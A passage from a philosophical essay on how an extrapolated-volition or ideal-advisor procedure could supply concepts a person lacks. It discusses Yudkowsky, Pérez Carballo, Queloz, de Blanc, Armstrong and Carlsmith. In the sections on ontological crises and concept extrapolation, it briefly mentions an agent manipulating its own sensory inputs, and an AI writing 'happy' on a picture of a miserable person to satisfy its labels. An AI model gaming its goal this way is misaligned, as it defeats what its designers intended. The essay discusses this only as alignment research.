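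The designer shows no favouritism under this rule, but he relies heavily on the advisor's sense that a concept fits. That sense can be misleading. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer reported that he had given 39 students the same personality profile, which each believed was written for them individually. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Full information would correct a mistake like theirs, because an advisor would know that the text described everybody equally well. But it would not correct the woman who feels ashamed when she thinks of herself as unchaste, since she may already have every fact right and her shame may show only how her parents raised her.

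### Including the concepts that explain

A stricter rule admits a concept only if people need it for the best explanations of what happens. Sider's view about structure supports a rule like this for social concepts. Pérez Carballo accepts the related principle that, other things being equal, a concept is good for the purposes of knowledge and understanding to the extent that it figures in good explanations. He doesn't claim to have a full theory of what makes concepts good, and he mainly aims to refute the idea that a concept is better the more natural the property it picks out.

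One of his arguments concerns hardness. Glass scratches steel but breaks more easily when something presses into it. Engineers therefore use different tests for different materials, and the tests can give different answers about which of two steels is harder. The tests don't seem to all measure a single natural property, yet hardness is a useful concept, partly because people adjust it to the material without noticing. The same may be true of "sexual harassment", which covers both a manager who demands sex in return for a promotion and a group of workmen who shout obscenities at the only woman on the site. Someone who insisted on one natural property might split the concept in two, and would then find it harder to explain why women leave both jobs.

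The explanation rule excludes "drapetomania" immediately, and it works fairly well for "unchaste". Suppose women in the clerk's town often resign after an affair becomes known. The best explanation is that their colleagues regard them as unchaste and shun them. An advisor can give this explanation without endorsing the concept, just as a historian can explain a witch trial by citing the villagers' beliefs about witches.

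A sceptic could use the same reasoning against "sexual harassment". The supervisor touched the clerk, he controlled her shifts, and she was afraid of losing her pay. These facts explain why she might leave, and we can state them all without using the concept of harassment. A defender can reply that the concept picks out a pattern, so one explanation covers thousands of offices where the details differ. This seems right, but it justifies including the concept only as a description of conduct. The explanation relies on the fact that women object to such conduct, and it works equally well whether or not they are right to object.

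The rule also depends on which facts need explaining. Pérez Carballo compares two raffles, each with three prizes. In one, three strangers win. In the other, three sisters who came to the fair together win, and everyone wants to know how that happened. He discusses several accounts of the difference. On one, a fact needs explaining if it is surprising. On another, which he draws from Sylvain Bromberger, a fact needs explaining if people believe there is a true answer but know enough to rule out every answer they can think of. Bromberger's account fits Wood well, because she sensed that none of the available descriptions captured what the professor was doing. But an employer who expects women to leave after a year or two would not be surprised when they did, and he would already have an answer that satisfied him. On both accounts, what needs explaining depends on what someone already believes.

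This makes the rule hard to apply to an advisor with full information. Nothing surprises him and he never lacks an answer, so on these accounts nothing cries out for explanation to him. The designer therefore has to take the questions from someone else. If he takes them from the clerk, she may be wondering only how to keep her supervisor happy, and the concepts she gets will be about his moods. If the designer asks why women leave the office and men stay, he is much more likely to arrive at "sexual harassment". A designer who asked why respectable families lose their standing would lead her advisor to think a good deal about honour.

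### Including the concepts that improve accuracy

O'Madagain (2019), in *Epistemic Injustice at the Conceptual Level*, argues that some concepts are objectively better because they lead to better beliefs. People want beliefs that are both likely to be true and informative. If you see a bluebird lay a blue egg, you can reasonably conclude that bluebirds lay blue eggs. You can't conclude that the birds in your garden do, because the garden also has robins and crows. A concept allows safer generalizations if the things it covers are alike, and more informative ones if it covers more things. O'Madagain uses this to explain why astronomers improved the concept "planet" by excluding Pluto. He also thinks that people who understand someone else's better concept can't excuse themselves from using it by saying "that is just not how I think about things".

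His account suggests that a designer should sometimes take concepts from whoever knows most about a subject. But things can be alike in one respect and not in another. The women who call their treatment harassment may differ in age, job and what happened to them, while the women a town calls unchaste have at least one thing in common by definition. So a designer has to know what he wants to predict about things to decide which concept groups them better.

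Pérez Carballo has developed a more exact measure, which began as a way of valuing questions. *Good Questions* (2018) starts from the statistician I. J. Good's idea that a question's value is how much its answer would, on average, improve your decision. Suppose you can win money by predicting how two coins will land, and someone offers to tell you about one of them. The better question is about the coin whose result would raise your expected winnings more. Pérez Carballo then replaces money with the accuracy of your beliefs, so that a question's value is how much you expect its answer to improve that accuracy.

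Pérez Carballo's working draft *New Boundary Lines* (2020) extends this approach to new concepts. He imagines Tom, who has beliefs about nothing except whether he is tired. Tom responds perfectly to his evidence and believes that he is doing as well as he can, which is true given the options he can think of. But he could do much better if other questions occurred to him, and new concepts make new questions available.

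Pérez Carballo mostly measures accuracy with the Brier score. For each possibility, one squares the difference between a person's credence in it and its truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The score is the sum of these squares with a minus sign in front, so a perfect score is 0 and worse scores are further below it.

The employer, for example, has records of 40 women, 11 of whom resigned. If he calls all the advances flirting, he has to give every woman the same 0.275 chance of resigning and 0.725 chance of staying. His score is −[(0.275 − 1)² + (0.725 − 0)²], or about −1.05, for a woman who resigned, and −[(0.275 − 0)² + (0.725 − 1)²], or about −0.15, for a woman who stayed. His average over all 40 is about −0.40. If he distinguishes unwelcome advances from welcome ones, he can use each group's resignation rate, and his average improves to about −0.30.

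Now suppose that ten of the 40 women are known to have had affairs, and eight of these ten resigned because their colleagues shunned them. An employer who classifies the ten as unchaste predicts resignations better than one who thinks about unwelcome advances.

| How the employer sorts the women | Resignation rates | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't sort them | 27.5% | −0.40 |
| Born on an even date (20) or an odd date (20) | 25% and 30% | −0.40 |
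| Advances unwelcome (20) or welcome (20) | 50% and 5% | −0.30 |
| "Unchaste" (10) or not (30) | 80% and 10% | −0.22 |

Sorting the women by date of birth would barely improve the accuracy of the employer's predictions, so accuracy is a good standard for leaving out pointless concepts. But it would let in "unchaste", which predicts resignations only because enough people in the office already use it against women.

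These figures cover only the employer's predictions about resignations, and they assume that he knows which advances were unwelcome. But acquiring a concept also gives a person more to be wrong about. In Pérez Carballo's simplest example, a person who distinguishes no possibilities at all gets a perfect score of 0. If she then distinguishes two possibilities and gives each a credence of 0.5, her score falls to −[(0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)²], or −0.5. The employer's score also falls if he acquires the concept of an unwelcome advance but doesn't yet know which advances were unwelcome. He now has four possibilities for each woman, since the advance was unwelcome or welcome and she resigned or stayed. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.025 and 0.475, and his expected score falls from −0.40 to about −0.65, so by the plain Brier score he is worse off for having drawn the distinction.

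Pérez Carballo is inclined to reject any scoring method that would lead a person to expect a better score from having no view about a question she has already considered. One alternative is to give points for each accurate belief, so that a person with more concepts can earn more points. But Carr (2015) argues that the most natural ways of scoring beliefs over different sets of propositions lead to a kind of "repugnant conclusion". In population ethics, that phrase refers to the claim that an enormous number of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. If points are added together, enough accurate but trivial beliefs about blurks could outweigh a good understanding of the clerk's office.

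Pérez Carballo's solution is to multiply each squared difference by a weight, so that accuracy about a proposition counts for more the more that proposition would help to explain some chosen fact. To show why the weights are necessary, he imagines creatures shaped like cubes and spheres. Pressing two of them together produces a new one. Two cubes sometimes produce a sphere, which is puzzling until someone distinguishes pure cubes from hybrid ones, much as geneticists distinguish people who carry a hidden trait from people who don't. Distinguishing pure spheres from hybrid spheres would add just as many new propositions but explain nothing. Without the weights, a score based on accuracy would treat the two distinctions alike.

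The earlier paper gives the example of a coin that has landed heads four times out of five. You have a credence of about 0.7 that it is heavily biased towards heads, and the same credence that the mint made it five days ago. If you score each question separately, you can expect to gain 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 from learning either answer. But only the bias would help explain the four heads. If errors about the bias count double, that question is worth 0.84, so you should ask it first.

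Pérez Carballo is explicit that a proposition has explanatory weight only relative to a fact that someone wants to explain, so assigning this weight requires choosing which questions matter. If you wanted to know why the coin was so shiny, its age would matter more than its bias. He also thinks a score for a person's beliefs should reflect her own judgements about what explains what.

His measure of explanation leaves the designer another choice. As a rough test, he says that a good explanation makes an event stable, meaning that it would still have happened if the background conditions had been somewhat different. A biased coin would still have landed mostly heads if you had thrown it a little harder. He lets the context determine which conditions to vary. If the designer varies only small details of life in the clerk's town, "unchaste" makes a woman's resignation quite stable, because her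 colleagues would have shunned her whichever desk she sat at. If the designer also varies the town's morals, it doesn't, because she would have stayed in a more tolerant town. A woman whose supervisor punishes her for refusing him has reason to leave in either town. So the designer can get the result that most people want only by choosing to vary the town's morals.

The measure doesn't rank concepts for Railton's advisor. With full information, he has a credence of 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. His Brier score is therefore 0 whichever concepts he uses, and weighting doesn't change it. If he earned points for each true belief instead, he would have a reason to acquire every concept, including "blurk". The measure is more useful for Brandt's procedure, in which people remain uncertain about many things.

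### Including the concepts people need

Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, gives practical concerns a larger role. He compares concepts to software. We can ask whether a computer executes its rules well, but also whether it should be running those rules. People usually criticize a belief as false or unjustified and take its concepts for granted. Queloz wants reasons for using those concepts, which he calls "reasons for reasons" because the concepts a person uses determine what she can treat as a reason to believe or do something. He concentrates on thick concepts that some societies have and others lack, such as blasphemy, chivalry and gaslighting.

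Queloz thinks it is not enough to ask, as Sider does, whether a concept matches the world's structure, because people also draw conclusions from applying it. Two concepts could cover exactly the same acts and still lead people to respond to those acts differently. Queloz therefore looks to the needs a concept meets, given what people care about, for reasons to use it.

An appraisal by need could start with the clerk's concerns. She wants to keep her income, work in peace and be judged by her work. The next step is to identify what stands in her way. Her supervisor controls her shifts, each incident looks too small to complain about, and her colleagues can't help if each sees only a few remarks. She needs a way to connect the incidents, anticipate what he will do if she refuses him, and explain the problem to her colleagues in a few words. One can then compare concepts by how well they would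 help her do this. "Bad manners" covers the remarks but not the change of shifts, and the usual response to a man with bad manners is to avoid him, which she can't do. "Sexual harassment" covers everything he did and gives her a reason to complain together with the others. The last step is to consider the drawbacks, such as the risk that he will retaliate. Unless these are very serious, she needs the concept.

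The same steps can justify "unchaste" for her uncles. They care about the family's honour, other families judge them by how their nieces behave, and they can't watch their nieces all day. They need a concept that makes young women ashamed of certain conduct even when nobody sees it. "Unchaste" does this very well, and the young women bear most of the burden.

Since an ideal-advisor theory is about one person's good, it seems natural to count only that person's needs. The clerk then needs to know how her uncles use "unchaste" to predict what they will do, but she doesn't need to apply it to herself. This result is sensible, and her advisor could reach it by learning facts about her concerns and situation. But it only settles which concepts he should want her to have, not which ones he should use himself. She needs a short label partly because, unlike him, she has limited memory and attention.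 The designer would have to add that the advisor should think about her in the concepts she needs.

The deferential wife is a harder case. Her main concern is her husband's comfort, and the concept "servile" would not help her with that. Appealing to needs she doesn't recognize, such as a need for respect, would make the theory circular, because people ordinarily call something a need if going without it would be bad for the person. To avoid this, the designer has to derive her needs from concerns she already has, which would leave her deference mostly unchanged.

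Counting only one person's needs is also harder to defend in an extrapolated volition, which combines the wishes of many people. Queloz asks what "mindware" a whole society should run on. If every need counts equally, the needs of three uncles outweigh those of one niece. Most people would say that her livelihood matters more than their reputation, but that is a moral judgement, and the uncles would reject it. A designer could instead give each person's idealized version the concepts that person needs. The uncles would then keep "unchaste", and the conflict would return when the machine combined their wishes with hers.

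### Whether explanatory power is an imported value

Someone who selects concepts for their accuracy or explanatory power also relies on values, though not moral ones. Accuracy is the easier value to defend. Anyone who says that Fred really wants box B already assumes that true beliefs should guide his choices in place of false ones, and a designer who prefers accurate concepts only extends that assumption to concepts. Every ideal-advisor theory already overrides some people's preference for keeping a comforting falsehood.

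Selecting concepts for their explanatory power goes a little further, because a person may want to know what will happen to her without caring why. A designer who selects concepts this way acts on a value she doesn't hold, so by definition he imports it. But the usual objection to imported values is that they let a designer decide what is good for someone, and a general preference for explanation gives him little power to do that. The clerk's advisor could understand perfectly why her colleagues shun women who have affairs and still want her to obey her uncles. The advisor could also understand why her supervisor changes her shifts and still want her to say nothing, because she needs the money.

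A designer gains much more power by choosing what the concepts have to explain. The clerk's advisor will focus on the supervisor if the designer asks why women leave the office, but on the clerk herself if he asks why her family is unhappy. Choosing the question is objectionable for the same reason as choosing her frame for her.

He could use her own questions as the standard. For the clerk this might be enough, since she has probably wondered why her shifts get worse whenever she objects to something, and a good answer would use the concept of sexual harassment. He could also let her extrapolated self choose the questions, although that self would need concepts to ask them. But people's questions reflect the concepts they already have. The narrator of *A Boy's Own Story* would ask what had made him ill. That question falsely assumes that something had, and good evidence could at least show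 him this. The deferential wife would probably ask which city would suit her husband and which friends he would like to see. Her questions assume nothing false, and the concepts that best answered them would make her better at deferring.

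## How could an extrapolated volition acquire concepts the person lacks?

People can't ask for concepts that would answer questions they have never thought of. Yudkowsky's Fred has this problem when his task is harder than choosing a box. Yudkowsky imagines him as a hunter-gatherer from the "Islets of Langerhans", where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code Fred would want for a safe and helpful AI. Fred would need new skills, perhaps more intelligence, and whole disciplines that his people lack. He would also have to "answer moral questions he doesn't know how to ask". Even a successful crash course would take years, and different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of them.

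Fred still has some wishes that apply to AI. He wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips, although he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is. A machine extrapolating his volition needs these concepts to determine that his wish applies, but Fred can have the wish without them. Similarly, Carmita Wood wanted the professor to leave her alone, and a machine could have identified this wish without giving her a new concept. It is harder to say whether she would have wanted to complain about him.

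### Which parts of the formula could supply concepts

Yudkowsky illustrates "knew more" only with a missing fact, so other parts of his formula, such as "thought faster," may be better sources of new concepts. In his example of thinking faster, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought would find a simple way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also extends the phrase to cover thinking smarter, for instance with more neurons. People invent concepts by thinking, so Wood might have come to see the professor's conduct as one kind of thing if she had thought for long enough. But she would have been thinking alone, whereas the women in Farley's group saw the pattern by comparing their experiences.

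Yudkowsky's phrase "had grown up farther together" fits their history better. He doesn't want the machine to extrapolate the person someone would become if she made her decisions "alone in a padded cell", so it has to predict how people would influence one another. Those influences could include the clerk's uncles as well as the kind of consciousness-raising group that helped Wood. Yudkowsky allows the extrapolation to leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. But deciding what to leave out requires a standard for good influences, which is as hard to find as a standard for good concepts.

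"Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" seems to let each person set that standard. The machine determines which of his desires Fred would want it to take into account before it works out his volition. A person could also have wishes about how she learns. Wood might have wanted to hear from other women who had left their jobs. But she could hardly have had a view about a concept she had never met, so she could more easily choose her teachers than what they taught her. The deferential wife might ask the machine to extrapolate her however her husband thinks best.

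Yudkowsky's formula therefore allows for new concepts, but he doesn't explain how the machine would supply them. He calls the procedure that turns knowledge about Fred into Fred's volition "the dynamic" and says only that it does something complicated. The machine might keep a person's values and replace her picture of the world with its own, or it might simulate her learning, arguing and living with other people.

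### Replacing the person's picture of the world

To replace Fred's picture of the world, the machine first builds a model of how he makes decisions. It separates the model into what he wants and what he believes, replaces his beliefs with its own, and works out what he would then choose. In the diamond case, that choice is box B. The procedure is attractive because it doesn't require simulating years of education, during which a persuasive teacher might talk Fred into something. If the machine already has the concept of sexual harassment, its model of Wood gets the concept immediately.

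The procedure works only if the machine's model of the world contains the things the person's values are about. Fred's desire survives the change because both he and the machine have the concept of a diamond. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes what can happen otherwise. He uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of what exists and what states those things can be in. Suppose an agent models the world using only classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model, which may not include atoms. The agent now has a more accurate model, but its goal is no longer well defined.

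A goal about the agent's own sensory inputs would avoid the problem, because those inputs stay the same when its model changes. But as de Blanc points out, the people who build agents care about changes in the world, and an agent with such a goal might just manipulate its inputs. He suggests translating the old goal into the new ontology instead. A program compares each state in the new model with the states in the old one, based on what the agent would observe there and where its actions would lead. It then gives each new state weights, adding up to 1, for the old states it corresponds to. The new state's value is the weighted average of those old states' values.

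De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand and wants to be at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and treated the new middle place as about half the old second place and half the old third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, which seems sensible. If it had wanted to stand in the old third place, the same translation would give the new fourth place a value of 1 and the new middle place a value of about 0.5.

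De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. It also has a more general limit when the new ontology contains an interpretive concept. The clerk used to rate trouble at work at −10 and a job without it at 10. Suppose the machine's model divides trouble into harassment and friction. If the translation matches both with the old "trouble", both get −10. The clerk might have rated harassment at −30 if she had learned the concept herself, but no choice of weights could give it a value below −10, because the translation averages her old ratings and an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it.

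Someone who worries about imported values may welcome this result, since the machine has added no attitude of its own. But the concept of harassment then only improves the machine's predictions. The machine would correctly identify the supervisor's treatment of the clerk as harassment, and on her behalf it would treat that harassment as exactly as bad as she had found "trouble". It would do better if it started from her more detailed reactions. Wood already found the professor's conduct demeaning, and a translation that matched harassment with "being demeaned" would reflect that. The result depends on which of the person's old categories the machine counts as her values.

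Research on a chess network provides some evidence that a capable machine's concepts may not match those people use. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. In its early layers, they could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to 50–65 per cent. Those layers might still contain the human concepts in a form that the researchers' methods missed. But if a machine understood offices the way this network understands chess, its designer might struggle to find anything in its model that corresponded to "respect" or "fairness".

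### Extending old concepts

In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, a researcher who works on this problem, uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts on which someone has built a goal break down. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept into the new model. Sometimes the old concept has one clear successor, as energy did when physicists adopted relativity. It can also have several successors. People once used "hot" both for how a day feels and for what makes it feel that way. Physicists now define temperature in terms of energy and entropy, while neuroscientists study the feeling. Other concepts, such as the ancient Greek element of air, have no real successor in modern physics.

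Fred's wish to improve himself shows how part of a value can survive such a change. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred hopes to grow into "a celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. Such beings are a myth, but Yudkowsky expects Fred's wish to deepen after he discovers this. Of its two parts, only the wish to be free of hatred has a clear successor. The wording of the wish doesn't show which part matters more to Fred, but the machine might learn this from how he would react to the discovery.

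Armstrong's own work began with a simpler example, in which an AI learns from pictures of smiling people labeled "happy" and unsmiling people labeled "sad", with the labels written on the pictures themselves. These pictures don't show whether the AI's goal should concern the faces or the words. This matters once the AI can change the words, because it can then write "happy" on a picture of a miserable person. Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the faces and words no longer match and propose both as possible goals.

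One of the clerk's values can similarly combine two aims that come to conflict. She may always have wanted to get on well with her supervisors, and with earlier ones this meant both pleasing them and being able to work in peace. Her present supervisor is pleased only when she puts up with being touched, so her old aim could now become either pleasing him or working in peace. A machine that detected this conflict would model her situation more accurately than one that kept acting to please him.

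Armstrong suggests that the machine could often be conservative and combine the possible successors, for instance by adding the logarithms of how well each one does. Suppose the machine scores pleasing colleagues and working in peace on a scale from 1 to 10. A job that scores 5 on both gets log 5 + log 5 = log 25, while a job that scores 9 on one and 1 on the other gets log 9 + log 1 = log 9, although both pairs of scores add up to 10. The machine therefore avoids sacrificing one value entirely to the other. But Armstrong grants that the method works badly when two values are directly opposed, and the supervisor's demands leave the clerk no balanced option.

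Armstrong's most encouraging example begins with the American declaration in 1776 that "all men are created equal" and ends with women getting the vote. He thinks one can trace a fairly straight line between the two, even though the result seems to contradict what its authors intended. The term "sexual harassment" similarly extended an older use of "harassment". So a machine might be able to supply a new concept by extending one the person already cares about.

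But the extension to votes for women looks natural partly because most people now accept it. An opponent of women's suffrage could have extended the concept differently, holding that men and women are equal because each rules in a separate sphere. Armstrong doesn't claim that there is a "true essence" of human value that would show which extension is correct. He says that judging whether a concept has been extended well depends on values that have to be extended too. So the machine needs some of the clerk's values to judge whether it has extended the others properly, and her concept of fairness may splinter at the same time as her concept of getting on at work.

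### Simulating learning and company

The other approach is to let a simulated version of the person form her own values as she learns. The simulated clerk encounters the concept of harassment, argues about it and decides how much it matters, so the machine doesn't have to translate "trouble" into "harassment" for her. This approach could also produce concepts that neither people nor the machine have yet. If someone had simulated women at Cornell in 1974 accurately enough, some of the simulated women might have met and coined the term "sexual harassment" a year before the real women did.

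A person who learns this way is also affected by the order in which she learns things and by who teaches her. Suppose a machine simulates the clerk's next ten years a hundred times. In every run, she eventually hears everything that a women's group and her uncles have to say about her supervisor. In 60 runs she joins the group first, and in 54 of these she ends up wanting to complain. In the other 40 her uncles reach her first, and she ends up wanting to complain in 10. Overall, she wants to complain in 64 runs and doesn't in 36, although she has heard the same facts and concepts in all of them.

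Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". It covers cases in which a person's extrapolated wish is random, unknown or too hard to compute. If there was too much spread, he wanted a young AI to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, he wanted the machine to keep their options open. This seems much better than concluding from a single run that the clerk wants to complain.

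But a designer can reduce the spread by choosing whom the clerk meets first. If every run begins with the women's group, 90 per cent of the simulated clerks want to complain. If every run begins with the uncles, 75 per cent want to keep quiet. Both results are more predictable than the original 64 per cent, but only because the designer has removed one of the ways the clerk's life could have gone. So a procedure can have low spread without treating the person fairly. The designer could instead start from the clerk's actual circumstances, but many women in 1974 knew few people who would have helped them see harassment as a common problem.

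Yudkowsky's other measure, "distance", concerns how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the actual person, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, she would readily agree if someone explained the wish to her. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, she would find it "blankly incomprehensible".

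By this measure, the concept of postpartum depression moved Wendy Sanford only a short distance, since a single meeting changed her view of her trouble. Edmund White's narrator would probably have needed much longer to stop thinking of himself as sick. Distance is a useful measure of how far the machine has moved from the person it is supposed to help, but it doesn't show whether a concept has improved that person's understanding. A woman who grew up ashamed of sex might agree at once that she was "unchaste", while the deferential wife might need years of argument to accept that she was servile.

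Yudkowsky wanted the machine's reasons to bring something about to weaken much faster with distance and spread than its reasons to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand. He thinks the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. This rule protects people from strange projects they would never have chosen.

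It works less well for the clerk, because advice to complain and advice to keep quiet can both be phrased as warnings. The simulated clerks who met the women's group first might say "don't let him get away with this", while those who met the uncles first might say "don't make this public". She will either complain or keep quiet, and she may regret either choice. If the machine treats a complaint as the intervention and silence as the default, its caution favours her supervisor.

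Perhaps the machine could extrapolate in small steps. The clerk would approve a slightly better-informed version of herself, who would approve the next version, and so on. This protects her from sudden changes, but small changes can still add up to a large one, and her first approval depends on the concepts she has now. If her uncles taught her to distrust the women's group, she might never approve the step that would introduce her to it. Yudkowsky thought that in ordinary life, a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people predict badly and too easily interfere with others "for their own good". He thought a very powerful machine needed different precautions, since granting someone a fatal wish after a warning would hardly help them.

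### Whether one procedure is correct

Order and company would be less of a problem if there were a single correct way to simulate the clerk. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that anything would make one way correct. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. He says its value is a bit like happiness, but he can explain it only in concepts that the actual Carlsmith can't form. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he already understands, but Galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake.

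The kind of theory Carlsmith is discussing allows no independent truth about value that could show which of the two is right, so he has to know whether the procedure that produced galaxy Joe was a good idealization or a kind of brainwashing. Smaller changes raise the same difficulty. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or logical errors, but everyone who reads it becomes an egoist. An altruist who hasn't read it may call this change brainwashing, even though he knows he would consider it an insight after reading the novel.

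Carlsmith considers several ways to choose a procedure. Full information seems the most natural standard, but it doesn't determine the order in which a person learns things, how to settle conflicts between her values, or how much weight to give her feelings against her principles.

A designer could use the procedure the person prefers. But she may be torn between procedures, as she is about other things. Her preference could also be a mistake. Someone might choose a procedure that made all her present beliefs permanent before she learned anything, and it would be odd to treat that choice as the only thing about her that nobody could question.

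The designer might then ask which procedure she would prefer if she were idealized, but this is circular, because he has to idealize her before he can ask. He could look for a procedure that the person it produces would approve of, but Carlsmith thinks this test is far too easy to pass. The clerk would probably be glad she had joined the women's group after ten years with it, but she might be just as grateful to her uncles after ten years of their advice, so both procedures might pass.

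Different procedures may still agree about a lot. Carlsmith expects that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to spend his life eating bricks, so he can reject that life without choosing among those versions. Such agreement may be enough for some of Yudkowsky's purposes, because a machine's designer might be content with any of several outcomes that people would welcome, even if no fact made one of them the correct extrapolation. But it doesn't help the clerk, whose simulated selves disagree about whether to complain.

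Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are better thought of as possible advisors, and that the actual person has to choose which of them to trust. He thinks that in choosing, she partly creates her values and doesn't just discover them. This is sensible advice for someone thinking about her own life, and it fits Yudkowsky's wish to leave options open where people haven't decided. But the clerk would have to choose among her advisors using the concepts she has now. If she thinks of her supervisor as a man with bad manners, the advisor who calls him a harasser may sound hysterical to her.

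### Learning concepts from a chess program

There is some evidence that a machine can teach people concepts they lack, though it comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside it for ideas that strong human players didn't have. They treated a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another to help with a task.

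They represented each possible concept as a pattern in the network's internal activity, and kept the ones that seemed both new and teachable. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained another AI player on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that player chose better moves. They then tried the remaining concepts on four leading grandmasters, each of whom worked through between 36 and 48 puzzles in three stages. The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

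All four grandmasters solved more of the puzzles in the last stage than in the first, although Schut and colleagues also describe a case in which the learning failed. Four players are too few to show how reliably the method works, but the result is encouraging. Schut and colleagues published a journal version in 2025. The grandmasters learned from examples, without needing a name or definition for each concept, much as the women in Farley's group had.

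The selection also resembles a limit on distance, because Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that another player couldn't learn and so avoided the kind that galaxy Joe might have tried to explain. The actual grandmasters learned the concepts themselves, and could study AlphaZero's moves and decide whether to play that way, whereas in an extrapolated volition, only a simulated version of the clerk might learn the new concept. The machine could then act on it for the actual clerk, who had never heard of it.

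The most important difference is that chess has a fixed goal. AlphaZero and the grandmasters both play to win, and the rules determine what counts as winning. A concept is worth learning if it helps them choose better moves, and a grandmaster who adopts one and starts losing has a good reason to give it up. But suppose the clerk learns the concept of sexual harassment, complains about her supervisor and loses her job. She may think she was right to complain, though a year earlier she would have thought the outcome a disaster. Both judgments would take into account that she lost her job, but learning the concept may have changed how much she was willing to give up to stop him.
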